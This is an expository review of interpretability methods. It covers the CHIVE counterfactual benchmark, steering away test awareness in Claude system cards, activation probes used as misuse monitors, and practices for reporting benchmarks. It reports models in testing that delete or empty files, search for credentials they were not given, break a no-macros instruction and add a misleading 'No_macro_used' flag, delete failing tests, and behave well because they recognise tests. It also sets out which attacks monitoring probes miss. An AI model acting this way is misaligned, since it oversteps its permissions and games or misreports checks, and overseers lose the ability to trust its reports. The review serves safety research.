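| What the predictor received | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
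| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No predictor did better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone, and Gemini did clearly worse with the NLA and the SAE. The result was the same on Qwen3-8B.

The researchers tried many ways to make the tools help. They allowed between two and ten calls, and between 16 and 64 tokens per call. Across these settings, the tools changed Opus's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. For short transcripts, they gave the agent the NLA's description of every token at once. They rewrote the prompts by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. They also trained extra activation oracles for Qwen3-8B, removed the filters on the claims, and tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. None of these changes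 produced any uplift.

The tools changed the agent's yes/no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, so the null result does not mean that the agents ignored them. The tools mostly pushed the agent toward answering that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The NLA's descriptions helped the agent in some cases but misled it in at least one other. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The agent was assessing a claim that stressing the need for natural-language replies would change the recommendation. The descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that do not, and the agent correctly became more doubtful of the claim. In another case, Gemma used the Twitch channel "xqc"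 in a tool call because that name was the default value for a different tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The researchers then took 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour and used a judge model to check whether any of the NLA's descriptions stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour. The judge found such a description for three claims, or 0.6%. Checking every token of each transcript raised the figure only to 1.2%, so poor choice of tokens does not explain the low rate. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour without connecting them.

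Weaker clues were more common. The judge found at least one supporting description for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. But adding these clues to the prediction from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

### Why the same tools help in auditing games

In auditing games, these tools have helped investigators find planted behaviours, possibly because fine-tuning leaves artefacts they can detect. For example, to find the secret word of a Taboo model, an investigator can look at which concepts are active as the model begins its answer and pick one that doesn't appear in the prompt. The randomNum error has no such anomaly because the parameter names that cause it are an ordinary part of the prompt.

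The differences that Szablewski and colleagues found between training methods are good evidence that auditing games can overstate how useful a tool is. They do not fully explain the null result, though, because the tools in CHIVE picked up relevant concepts without the help of any artefact.

Another possibility is that the tools describe what an activation contains, whereas CHIVE concerns what caused a behaviour. Because an NLA's training rewards reconstruction, a false statement about a cause may barely lower its reward. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this by making one claim in a description false. The altered description still picked out the right activation from 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the original. The false claim raised the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees, whereas a description of a different activation raised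 it by almost 24 degrees.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They showed Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then a last question in which it marked a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether the square had caused the mistake.

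Bazzani and Mossing improved the NLA by giving it activations from more layers and positions and by rewarding true statements. Its scores rose on most of their tests, but not on this one. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done on a different input, that the information may be present but not help reconstruction, or that the NLA may not yet have learned to report it.

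This account fits NLAs and SAEs better than activation oracles. An agent can ask an oracle directly whether the parameter names caused an error, yet the oracles did not help either, possibly because their training gave them little practice with questions about causes.

A third possible explanation is that the baseline agent already had the information the tools could provide. In an auditing game, the investigator starts without the planted secret, whereas in CHIVE the cause is always in the prompt, because the researchers find it by editing the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found the same redundancy in simpler tests of extracting facts.

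The other half of the CHIVE study supports this account. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved a great deal, and on new claims each scored within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which only read the transcripts. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict Qwen3-8B's behaviour, and vice versa. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the models gained no measurable advantage from access to their own internals.

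Some of the causes found with NLAs may also be easy to guess. The researchers described four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs, left out the causes, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 for their five best hypotheses. For every behaviour, the cause found with the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of samples. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the test suggests that auditors often need more help choosing between hypotheses than thinking of them.

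Redundancy cannot fully explain the tools' failure, because an AUROC of 0.81 leaves room for improvement. The evidence best fits the view that the tools mostly repeated what the transcript showed and left out the causal link, which the transcript did not show either. Artefacts probably explain the success of tools in auditing games better than they explain the failure here.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

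Researchers could tell these accounts apart by changing one condition at a time and measuring how much the same tools help the same predictor. The quirks that Szablewski and colleagues planted would suit this because each has a trigger and a reaction, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts. An edit can then remove the trigger, as in CHIVE.

| Condition to vary | Expected result if this is the main explanation |
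|---|---|
| Narrow fine-tuning or a method that leaves fewer traces, with the quirk equally frequent | Artefacts: uplift falls when there are fewer traces |
| Naming the quirk or predicting the effect of an edit, on the same model | Contents and causes: the tools help only with naming |
| Showing or hiding the original transcript | Redundancy: the tools help only when the transcript is hidden |

More than one of these results could appear, because the explanations are compatible. If a tool helped auditors when the transcript was hidden, that would only show that it had been giving them information they already had from the transcript. It would not make the tool useful, because a real auditor can usually read the transcript.

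If the problem is identifying causes, researchers would still need to know whether the activations contain the missing causal information. They could train an activation oracle on CHIVE claims and compare it with a model trained on the same claims but given only transcripts. If the oracle did better, that would suggest that current tools miss information the activations contain. If it did no better, the activations might lack the information, or the training might have been inadequate.

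In a related experiment, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the model's weights and answers questions about the model's own conduct. Part of its training used counterfactual questions made with CHIVE's method. On five new tests, including ones for lying, reward hacking and giving in to a user's opinion, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model that read the transcripts and 0.796 for an activation oracle.

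This suggests that training on verifiable questions can bring out more than current activation tools do. It is weaker evidence about why, for two reasons. First, the CHIVE-style questions belonged to a stage that taught the observer to reason before answering, but the observer scored best when it answered without reasoning. Second, two larger outside models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper takes as evidence that sharing weights helps. But both scored well below the outside model that had no such training, so something else may have held them back.

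### Limits of the CHIVE test

Doing well on CHIVE is not useful in itself, because anyone who can sample the model can run the edit and see what happens. The researchers argue that any test of explanations with a checkable answer has this weakness. They offer CHIVE as a proxy for questions of the same form whose answers nobody can check, and consider failure on it a bad sign for those harder cases.

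Most of CHIVE's behaviours, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story, are also simpler than the ones that worry safety researchers. Anthropic's post about *Would this change your answer?* suggests that a model may have a clearer representation of a more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which would make that behaviour easier for a tool to read. The post still recommends treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive evidence until the tools do better.

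In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the study, Marks called it a fair test that lowered his confidence in the tools' reliability. But he did not consider it the strongest case for interpretability, since behavioural methods can answer every question in it. He expects more from the tools when a clean edit is impossible. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone only because it suspects a test, and it is very hard to build a realistic scenario in which a model could kill a person.

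Another commenter asked whether the tools more often missed the right cause or suggested a wrong one, and whether some behaviours involve too little internal processing for a tool to detect. Marks had mentioned a model that picks the first television programme in a list, and the commenter suggested that most such lists in its training data may start with the best one. The tools tended to push predictions toward "no effect", which suggests that they more often missed the cause, although the Twitch case shows that a misleading description can have the same result.

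The test also does not cover steering vectors or activation patching, because it bans interventions. No one knows the highest score a read-only tool could reach, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. A follow-up could let the predictor steer or patch the model on other prompts, but not on the one being tested, so that it could learn how the model responds to interventions without running the experiment it has to predict.

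## Judging methods by their use on frontier models

Developers now use interpretability methods on their newest models, before release and during deployment. These cases test a method under conditions that no benchmark reproduces. They are also hard to judge, because there is no known right answer to check the results against, and the developer usually runs the analysis, interprets it and decides what to publish.

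### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, describes 100 "honeypot" scenarios in which a model could benefit from misbehaving. In one, the model plays a company assistant that has been sharing the company's techniques with students and could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 took none, but in over 80% of them it said that the situation looked like a test.

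Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. They collected 14 vectors that might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one stating that the assistant was being tested and another that it was talking to a user. The researchers subtracted each vector in turn at every token.

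All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. The most effective ones raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8% or 9%, while most of the others produced rates of 1% to 5%, or zero.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents this as a case in which a developer lost the ability to evaluate a frontier model and interpretability researchers restored it. Google DeepMind also points out that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and that SAE features did not beat it despite years of research on SAEs.

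The evidence supports a more modest claim about the model. The 8% figure is close to the largest of 14 results, and 8 cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. The figure was also measured with the model's activations altered, and the model may behave differently in real use. Even the highest rate was below Sonnet 4's.

Other tests gave smaller effects. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested every time and never misbehaved. With steering, it misbehaved in one or a few of them, whereas Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. On a test about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, even with steering. Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also improved in other ways. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reached a similar view because the model also improved in situations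 that gave it no clue it was being tested.

### Suppressed awareness or a side effect?

Subtracting a vector might disturb the model so much that it behaves badly, or remove something besides test awareness, such as a representation of ethical conduct. In the file-deletion scenario, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which Anthropic says is unusual for a model that misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggested that steering might have pushed the model to take every available action or made it reason less well.

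Several checks can help to tell these explanations apart.

| Check | Expected if the vector suppresses awareness | Result for Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract random vectors of the same size | No misbehaviour | None with ten random SAE features |
| Steer in scenarios the model rarely recognises | Little change | None on the financial-crime test, where it mentioned tests 10% of the time |
| Predict unsteered behaviour from the same features | More active when the model behaves well | Weak, but better than chance |
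| Measure ability on ordinary tasks | No loss | Anthropic discarded garbled answers and called for more systematic measures |
| Make the scenario more realistic | Similar misbehaviour without steering | Anthropic recommended more realistic tests |

The random vectors rule out the simplest side effect, that any push of this size causes misbehaviour. Some random directions could still cause it, because even if 26% did, a sample of ten would contain none about 5% of the time. The random vectors also can't show whether a vector includes something about ethics. Anthropic thought this unlikely, since its prompt pairs never mention good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out.

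The financial-crime result fits the idea that steering has no effect when there is little awareness to remove. But the model may refuse to commit such crimes under any conditions, so a better check would use scenarios in which the unsteered model sometimes misbehaves.

Predicting unsteered behaviour matters because a vector can strongly affect a model when researchers steer with it, yet play no part in what the model normally does. Anthropic collected ten responses to each honeypot prompt from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version mentioned tests so often that too few responses without a mention were left to study. Among responses that didn't mention tests, the features separated good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance. Awareness of this kind therefore explains little of the variation between responses.

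The last check is the most convincing because it does not alter the model. If the ordinary model deleted the files in a realistic version of the maintenance-window scenario, the evidence would not depend on the steering vector. This check is also the hardest to carry out, because realistic tests are difficult to write, which was the reason for using steering.

Steering at several strengths also helps, because strengthening a feature does not always increase the related behaviour. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic describes a transcript in which the model searched for login credentials nobody had given it. Adding a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model refuse to continue. Subtracting the feature also stopped the search, but the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. A researcher who tried only one direction and measured only how often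 the model searched for credentials could draw the wrong conclusion about what the feature does.

### Later system cards

Anthropic compared its internal measure of Mythos Preview's test awareness with real use. It applied the verbalizer of an NLA at the start of each of the model's replies. In automated audits, it found awareness in 7.6% of turns, and in most of these the model wrote nothing about being tested. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts of coding sessions inside the company, only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed signs of awareness, so the verbalizer was not finding awareness everywhere. Coding sessions are a lenient control, however, because real conversations with high stakes might produce more false signs. A probe trained to detect the same concept agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

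Anthropic also improved the control vectors by making them with the same procedure as the real vectors, but from pairs of sentences unrelated to test awareness, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing test awareness made the model moderately more cooperative with human misuse and had much less effect on deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. These experiments used an early version of the model, so the exact rates may not apply to the released version.

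The internal evidence did change what Anthropic did during training. Anthropic sampled training transcripts and flagged any in which an SAE feature for a worrying concept, such as deception, was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. In one group, the model being trained was asked to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool. It emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt was active as it did so. Training on such cases might teach a model to ignore restrictions. Anthropic sometimes fixed the training problems it found this way, but it doesn't say how often or compare the method with a monitor that only reads the text.

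In other cases the tools disagreed. Mythos Preview was told to do a task without macros, used them anyway, and then added an unused variable called "No_macro_used" set to "True". The verbalizer's text described this as a signal to potential checkers, while the model's written reasoning never mentioned grading. In a similar case, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken. The verbalizer's texts referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, but no SAE feature for grader awareness was active. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that its SAEs might be too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but the prompt in the second case made reward depend on passing tests, so the verbalizer could have been repeating the context. Anthropic did not test whether the supposed awareness affected the model's actions.

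The internal evidence does not seem to have determined how Anthropic released the model. *Overview*, an outside summary of the system card, attributes the restricted release to the model's cyber capabilities. Interpretability did have a role in an earlier decision, since *Section 4a* of the same summary reports that interpretability researchers were on the team for a new 24-hour period of alignment testing, which Anthropic required before staff could use the model in agentic tools.

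A worrying internal result does not necessarily delay a release. allthings.how reports that suppressing Claude Opus 4.7's test awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than in earlier models, and that Anthropic released the model without fully resolving the finding. Anthropic had also asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of the alignment section, and the review noted that the company had prepared the assessment under time pressure.

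Internal evidence suggested that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning understated a problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, compares several of Anthropic's figures. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. The verbalizer found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, but much of that awareness may be harmless. The fairer comparison is with the 0.5% of episodes in which the verbalizer found signs of exploiting the grader. That makes the gap fivefold instead of fiftyfold, and even these two measures do not count quite the same thing.

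The critique also points out a failed control. When Anthropic suppressed a meaningless direction in Opus 4.8, the model mentioned tests less often, by roughly as much as with the real vectors. In Sonnet 4.5, random vectors had a smaller effect. A model mentioning tests less often is therefore poor evidence that it is less aware of being tested, and researchers need to check the effect of meaningless vectors on every model. Anthropic still rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. It acknowledged that reading the model's reasoning may not be enough to monitor for grader awareness.

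In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still showed significant awareness of tests and grading, which it did not always put into words. Anthropic also introduced more detailed measurements of this awareness.

The same question applies to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. According to Forkast, a trade publication, the outside tester Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model used high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handles difficult requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of those requests came from real use, which makes them harder to recognise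 as tests, but the 41.1% figure leaves open how much of Astra's good behaviour in other tests depends on recognising them. Steering experiments like Anthropic's could help answer that.

Forkast also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to read than its predecessor's. Internal methods would have more to add in such a model, but researchers would also have more trouble confirming the results.

### Probes as live monitors

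Developers can measure the performance of probes that monitor for misuse much better than that of these audits, because they can run the probes on labelled examples. A probe takes little compute to run because it reads activations the model has already computed.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with language models that read and classified the same requests. They chose test data that differed from the training data. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier with two probes, a simple linear one and the one the researchers selected for further study.

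| Error | Selected probe | Linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
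| Missed attacks hidden in a narrative | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |
| Weighted average of all errors | 2.6% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The linear probe averages its score over every token, so a short harmful request barely changes the score of a prompt with several hundred thousand tokens. The selected probe scores windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score. This made it comparable to Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. It did better than Flash on known jailbreaks and worse on attacks hidden in a narrative.

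The weighted average counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million short requests are attacks. At the rates in the table, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 78 would be real, so a developer could not sensibly block every request the probe flags.

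The solution is to use the probe for clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a language model. When the researchers sent about 8% of requests to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone. One such combination cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers plotted this trade-off on the test data, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

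Anthropic has a similar system for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of the model as it writes an answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores.

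The researchers ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05%. False alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic, since some of the flagged requests may have been harmful.

| System | Cost relative to the older system | Traffic flagged | Serious holes found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
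| Older system | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Two language-model classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe followed by one classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the extra computation is about 1% of what running the model takes. The evidence on robustness is much weaker, because the last figure in the table comes from a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. If the probe system had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the two classifiers, the testers would have expected about 1.7, and would have found one or none about 48% of the time. The probe system also flagged more traffic than the two classifiers did.

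Cunningham and colleagues give evidence that the probe adds information. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, its errors overlapped less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' errors did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier worked best. They chose the weights on the test data, which favours the combination, but equal weights did almost as well. However, the probe alone flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifiers did.

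Neither system shows that anyone understands how the model represents a weapon or a cyberattack. A probe can be a good monitor without explaining anything, so its success is little evidence of whether SAEs or verbalizers describe a model correctly.

### Four questions for a case

A reader can ask four questions about any report that an interpretability method helped with a real model.

1. **What happened without the tool?** The comparison should include the cheapest plausible alternative. Anthropic struggled to trace changes in Mythos Preview's behaviour to particular internal representations, but sometimes found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases. A report that had mentioned only a successful internal explanation would have hidden this.
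2. **Did anyone confirm the finding by other means?** The best confirmation does not use the model's internals. The researchers who suspected badly translated training examples of making Opus 4.6 answer in Russian found such examples in the data. Two internal tools that agree are weaker evidence, because both may respond to the same words in the prompt.
3. **How often did the tool fail?** The report should give false alarms and misses separately, along with the number of cases that the researchers examined and discarded.
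4. **Did the developer grade its own method?** This includes the models that do the grading. According to the LessWrong critique, the automated audits of Opus 4.8 used Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7, one to probe the model and the other to score it. A good score may reflect assumptions that all three models share.

The table applies the questions to four of the cases above.

| Case | Comparison | Confirmation | Failures reported | Who judged |
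|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering Sonnet 4.5 | Unsteered model and random vectors | Weak prediction of unsteered behaviour | Range of results across all 14 vectors | Anthropic |
| Flagging Mythos Preview's training transcripts | None given | People read the transcripts | No false-lead rate | Anthropic |
| Gemini probes | Three language models | Labelled test requests | Errors for each kind of request | Google DeepMind |
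| Claude probes | Systems without probes | Attacks by recruited testers | Traffic flagged and holes found | Anthropic, with outside testers |

The evidence is strongest for the probes, partly because their task is easier. Experts can label a request as harmful, but nobody can label an activation as "suspects a test". The evidence for steering is still fairly strong, because the study included controls and reported results that weakened its main claim. The transcript monitoring is good evidence that the tool can find problems, but it doesn't show how many the tool missed or whether a text search would have found the same ones.

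Developers grading their own methods is a smaller problem when the measure is concrete. Outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, attacked versions of Anthropic's classifier system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also appeared at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed conference. Reviewers can check the paper's arithmetic and design, but they can't repeat its measurements on a month of real traffic.

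### Successes without a denominator

Developers can publish the investigations that worked and leave out the rest. Suppose a team uses a tool in 50 investigations, and in five of them it produces a convincing but wrong explanation. If the team publishes only those five, readers can't distinguish its tool from one that works.

The objection is worth taking seriously. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google and Anthropic both mention tests that taught them a lot but don't publish the results. The developer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld full results from tests on blackmail and similar scenarios because the model often wrote that it was being tested and the company no longer trusted the results. That was a sensible reason not to rely on the tests, but outsiders still couldn't see the numbers.

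Anthropic also reports some failures, including the noisy probe and the missing SAE feature in Mythos Preview, and Google DeepMind published its negative results on SAEs. But most of these failures happened within investigations that the companies chose to publish. The objection mainly concerns investigations that a team abandoned because the tool found nothing.

A developer could list the internal analyses it plans before an audit starts, then report on all of them afterwards. This would reduce the problem without giving anyone access. The developer could still choose easy questions, but readers would know how many it had tried.

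Outside testers could check more, depending on what they can see. Testers who only have the model's outputs can check some claims about test awareness. For example, the LessWrong critique reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Opus 4.8 could tell evaluations from real use with 79% accuracy when asked. But testers can't use outputs alone to check whether a verbalizer's description is true or whether a steering vector does what its label suggests.

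Testers with access to activations could repeat the steering on the version that users get, using their own control vectors. With existing methods, they could also give a judge the verbalizer's descriptions for one transcript paired with the text of another, and count how often the judge still reports hidden awareness. If the rate barely fell, the judge would be finding awareness in almost any description.

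Testers would also need permission to publish what they found and a log of every investigation in which the company used the tool, including the ones it dropped. Without the log, an outside team could confirm the published cases but not learn how often the tool fails. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, would also need that failure rate.

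## Running benchmarks that stay informative

Researchers also tend to leave failed cases out of published work. Barez and colleagues list this among five faults in how researchers evaluate interpretability methods. Benchmark designers can prevent each fault, mostly through choices made before testing starts.

### Five faults and how to prevent them

Researchers often develop a method for one purpose and use it for another, so it is unclear which score matters. Defining the benchmark by a job and opening it to any method solves this. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* recommends naming who will act on a result and what they would do. For example, a developer who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know which training examples to change, while an auditor checking compliance needs a summary of the whole system. The paper's checklist also asks researchers to carry out the proposed action themselves,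 on large models and realistic data. This is still uncommon. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them not actionable enough.

Cherry-picked examples make a method look better than it is. If a method gives a convincing explanation for one behaviour in five, a researcher who tries it on 30 behaviours will have about six successes, enough to fill a paper. A benchmark should therefore fix the list of cases in advance or draw it at random, and count every case, including those where the method returned nothing.

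Many papers also leave out baselines, or compare interpretability methods only with one another, which *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* calls "grading on a curve". Benchmark organisers should run simple baselines themselves, because a team entering a new method has little reason to tune the competing methods well. Barez and colleagues suggest random directions, single neurons, principal components and, where labels exist, probes. For most safety tasks, the baselines should also include prompting and fine-tuning.

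Poor reproducibility often comes from settings and random seeds whose influence nobody reports. Barez and colleagues measure the influence of settings as

sensitivity = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

If a method scores 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 at three reasonable settings, its sensitivity is 0.25. A rival that scores 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82 has the same average and a sensitivity of 0.05, so it is safer for someone who cannot tune on real cases. Organisers can also ask for code and run it with several seeds. Shared software may make this easier. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework that covers an experiment from recording activations to evaluation, and reproduces two established studies with it.

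The last fault is rewarding explanations that persuade people over ones that are true of the model. A benchmark can avoid this by testing what an explanation implies, as CHIVE did by editing prompts. If a language model has to grade written explanations, it should compare them with a known answer. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used two judge models and kept the lower score, because they thought it worse to credit a false mechanism than to undervalue an incomplete one. On a sample of 68 explanations, the judges' grades agreed substantially with those of human raters.

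### What a report should contain

The table lists the main items for a hypothetical study in which a team tests whether an SAE helps an AI agent find planted behaviours.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction made beforehand | The SAE will raise the share of behaviours found by at least 10 percentage points (posted publicly before the test) |
| Held-out set | 20 behaviours that nobody used for tuning, and 20 models with no planted behaviour |
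| Tuning budget | 50 settings and 100 hours of agent time for each method, including the agent without tools |
| Result | 45% without the SAE, 52% with it |
| Negative results | No gain on the six behaviours that need a trigger; two other SAE sizes did no better |
| Spread | Gain of −3 to 15 points across three models, and 1 to 12 points across five seeds |

Here the SAE helped on average, but the prediction failed. If the team had not posted the prediction, the report could have presented the seven-point gain as a success. If the team notices afterwards that the SAE helped most with behaviours about politics, that is worth reporting as a new hypothesis, but it needs testing on new data because the existing data suggested it. The held-out set must also stay separate from the cases used to develop the tools. AuditBench partly ensured this by limiting tool development to 12 of its models.

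A negative claim should cover only what the researchers examined. Barez and colleagues suggest saying that a search found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists.

A report should also state the assumptions under which an experiment reveals a cause. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers must disclose these assumptions whenever they make causal claims. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the substituted activations resemble ones the model could produce normally. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that some altered prompts violate this assumption and produce spurious effects. It adds that scoring the model by probabilities instead of logits can change which parts look most important. A careful report would give results for both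 scores.

### Claims that a test could refute

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability can help evaluate models only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the word for "the" must be masculine or feminine. The model chooses the masculine. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that causes this choice and claims that it responds to doctors, and that the model is therefore inferring gender from profession.

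A claim is falsifiable if some experiment could prove it wrong. For example, the claim that a neuron activates on sentences about doctors would be false if the neuron stayed inactive on many of them. Lee and colleagues think many claims about features are hard to test in this way, because changing a feature may affect several behaviours at once or have different effects on similar inputs, and several features may influence the same behaviour.

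A reproducible claim holds across repeated runs and on inputs unlike the original data. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that seems to show gender bias about doctors might only be responding to the person's stated gender, which is not evidence of bias. Lee and colleagues also cite an SAE feature for refusing requests, which researchers found using chat-formatted text and which did not carry over to web text.

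A predictive claim specifies what will happen in untested conditions. If the neuron responds to doctors, it should activate on a sentence about a female doctor, and if it responds to men, it should not. A developer needs to know which is true before changing the neuron, because removing a neuron that encodes stated gender could damage correct translations.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their standard.

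| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which pass their predictions through concepts that experts define | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three criteria. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, and the reproducibility rating for probes seems generous, given that Google DeepMind's linear probe missed 99% of the attacks inside very long prompts. The standard is more useful for judging a single claim than for ranking methods.

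### A shared record of claims

Even careful papers can contradict each other. Two peer-reviewed studies proposed competing explanations of how small networks learn group operations, which are mathematical operations such as addition on a clock face. A third study found that both explanations were partly right, and that the two studies couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed.

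Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that don't fit in a paper. It would link each claim to the assumptions and experiments behind it, down to individual plots. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would mark every claim that depended on it and alert the people following those claims. For example, when Chanin audited SAEBench and found two of its measures unsound, the platform could have flagged the claims about Matryoshka SAEs that relied on them.

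Lan and colleagues argue that practical success doesn't remove the need for an audit, because somebody still has to define what steering a model well means and check that the benchmark resembles real use. In response to the objection that standards could stifle a young field, they say they want only minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

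The bigger obstacle is getting people to take part. Lan and colleagues have not yet gathered users, and researchers get little credit for checking other people's work. The team hopes public profiles listing each person's reviews and replications will change this.

### Competitions

Competition organisers can hide the test cases and run every entry under the same conditions. In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which Štefánik and colleagues planned to announce in July 2026, entries predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will still solve it after the problem is changed. Each test item specifies the problem, the model and the type of change.

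For each problem, the organisers' mathematicians write a short program that computes the right answer for new inputs, such as different side lengths for a triangle. The organisers can then generate as many variants as they need and run the model on them. The correct label is 0 if the model gets most of the variants wrong and 1 otherwise. The organisers plan to leave out items without a clear result, which makes the labels more reliable but also makes the test easier than real use, where unclear cases occur.

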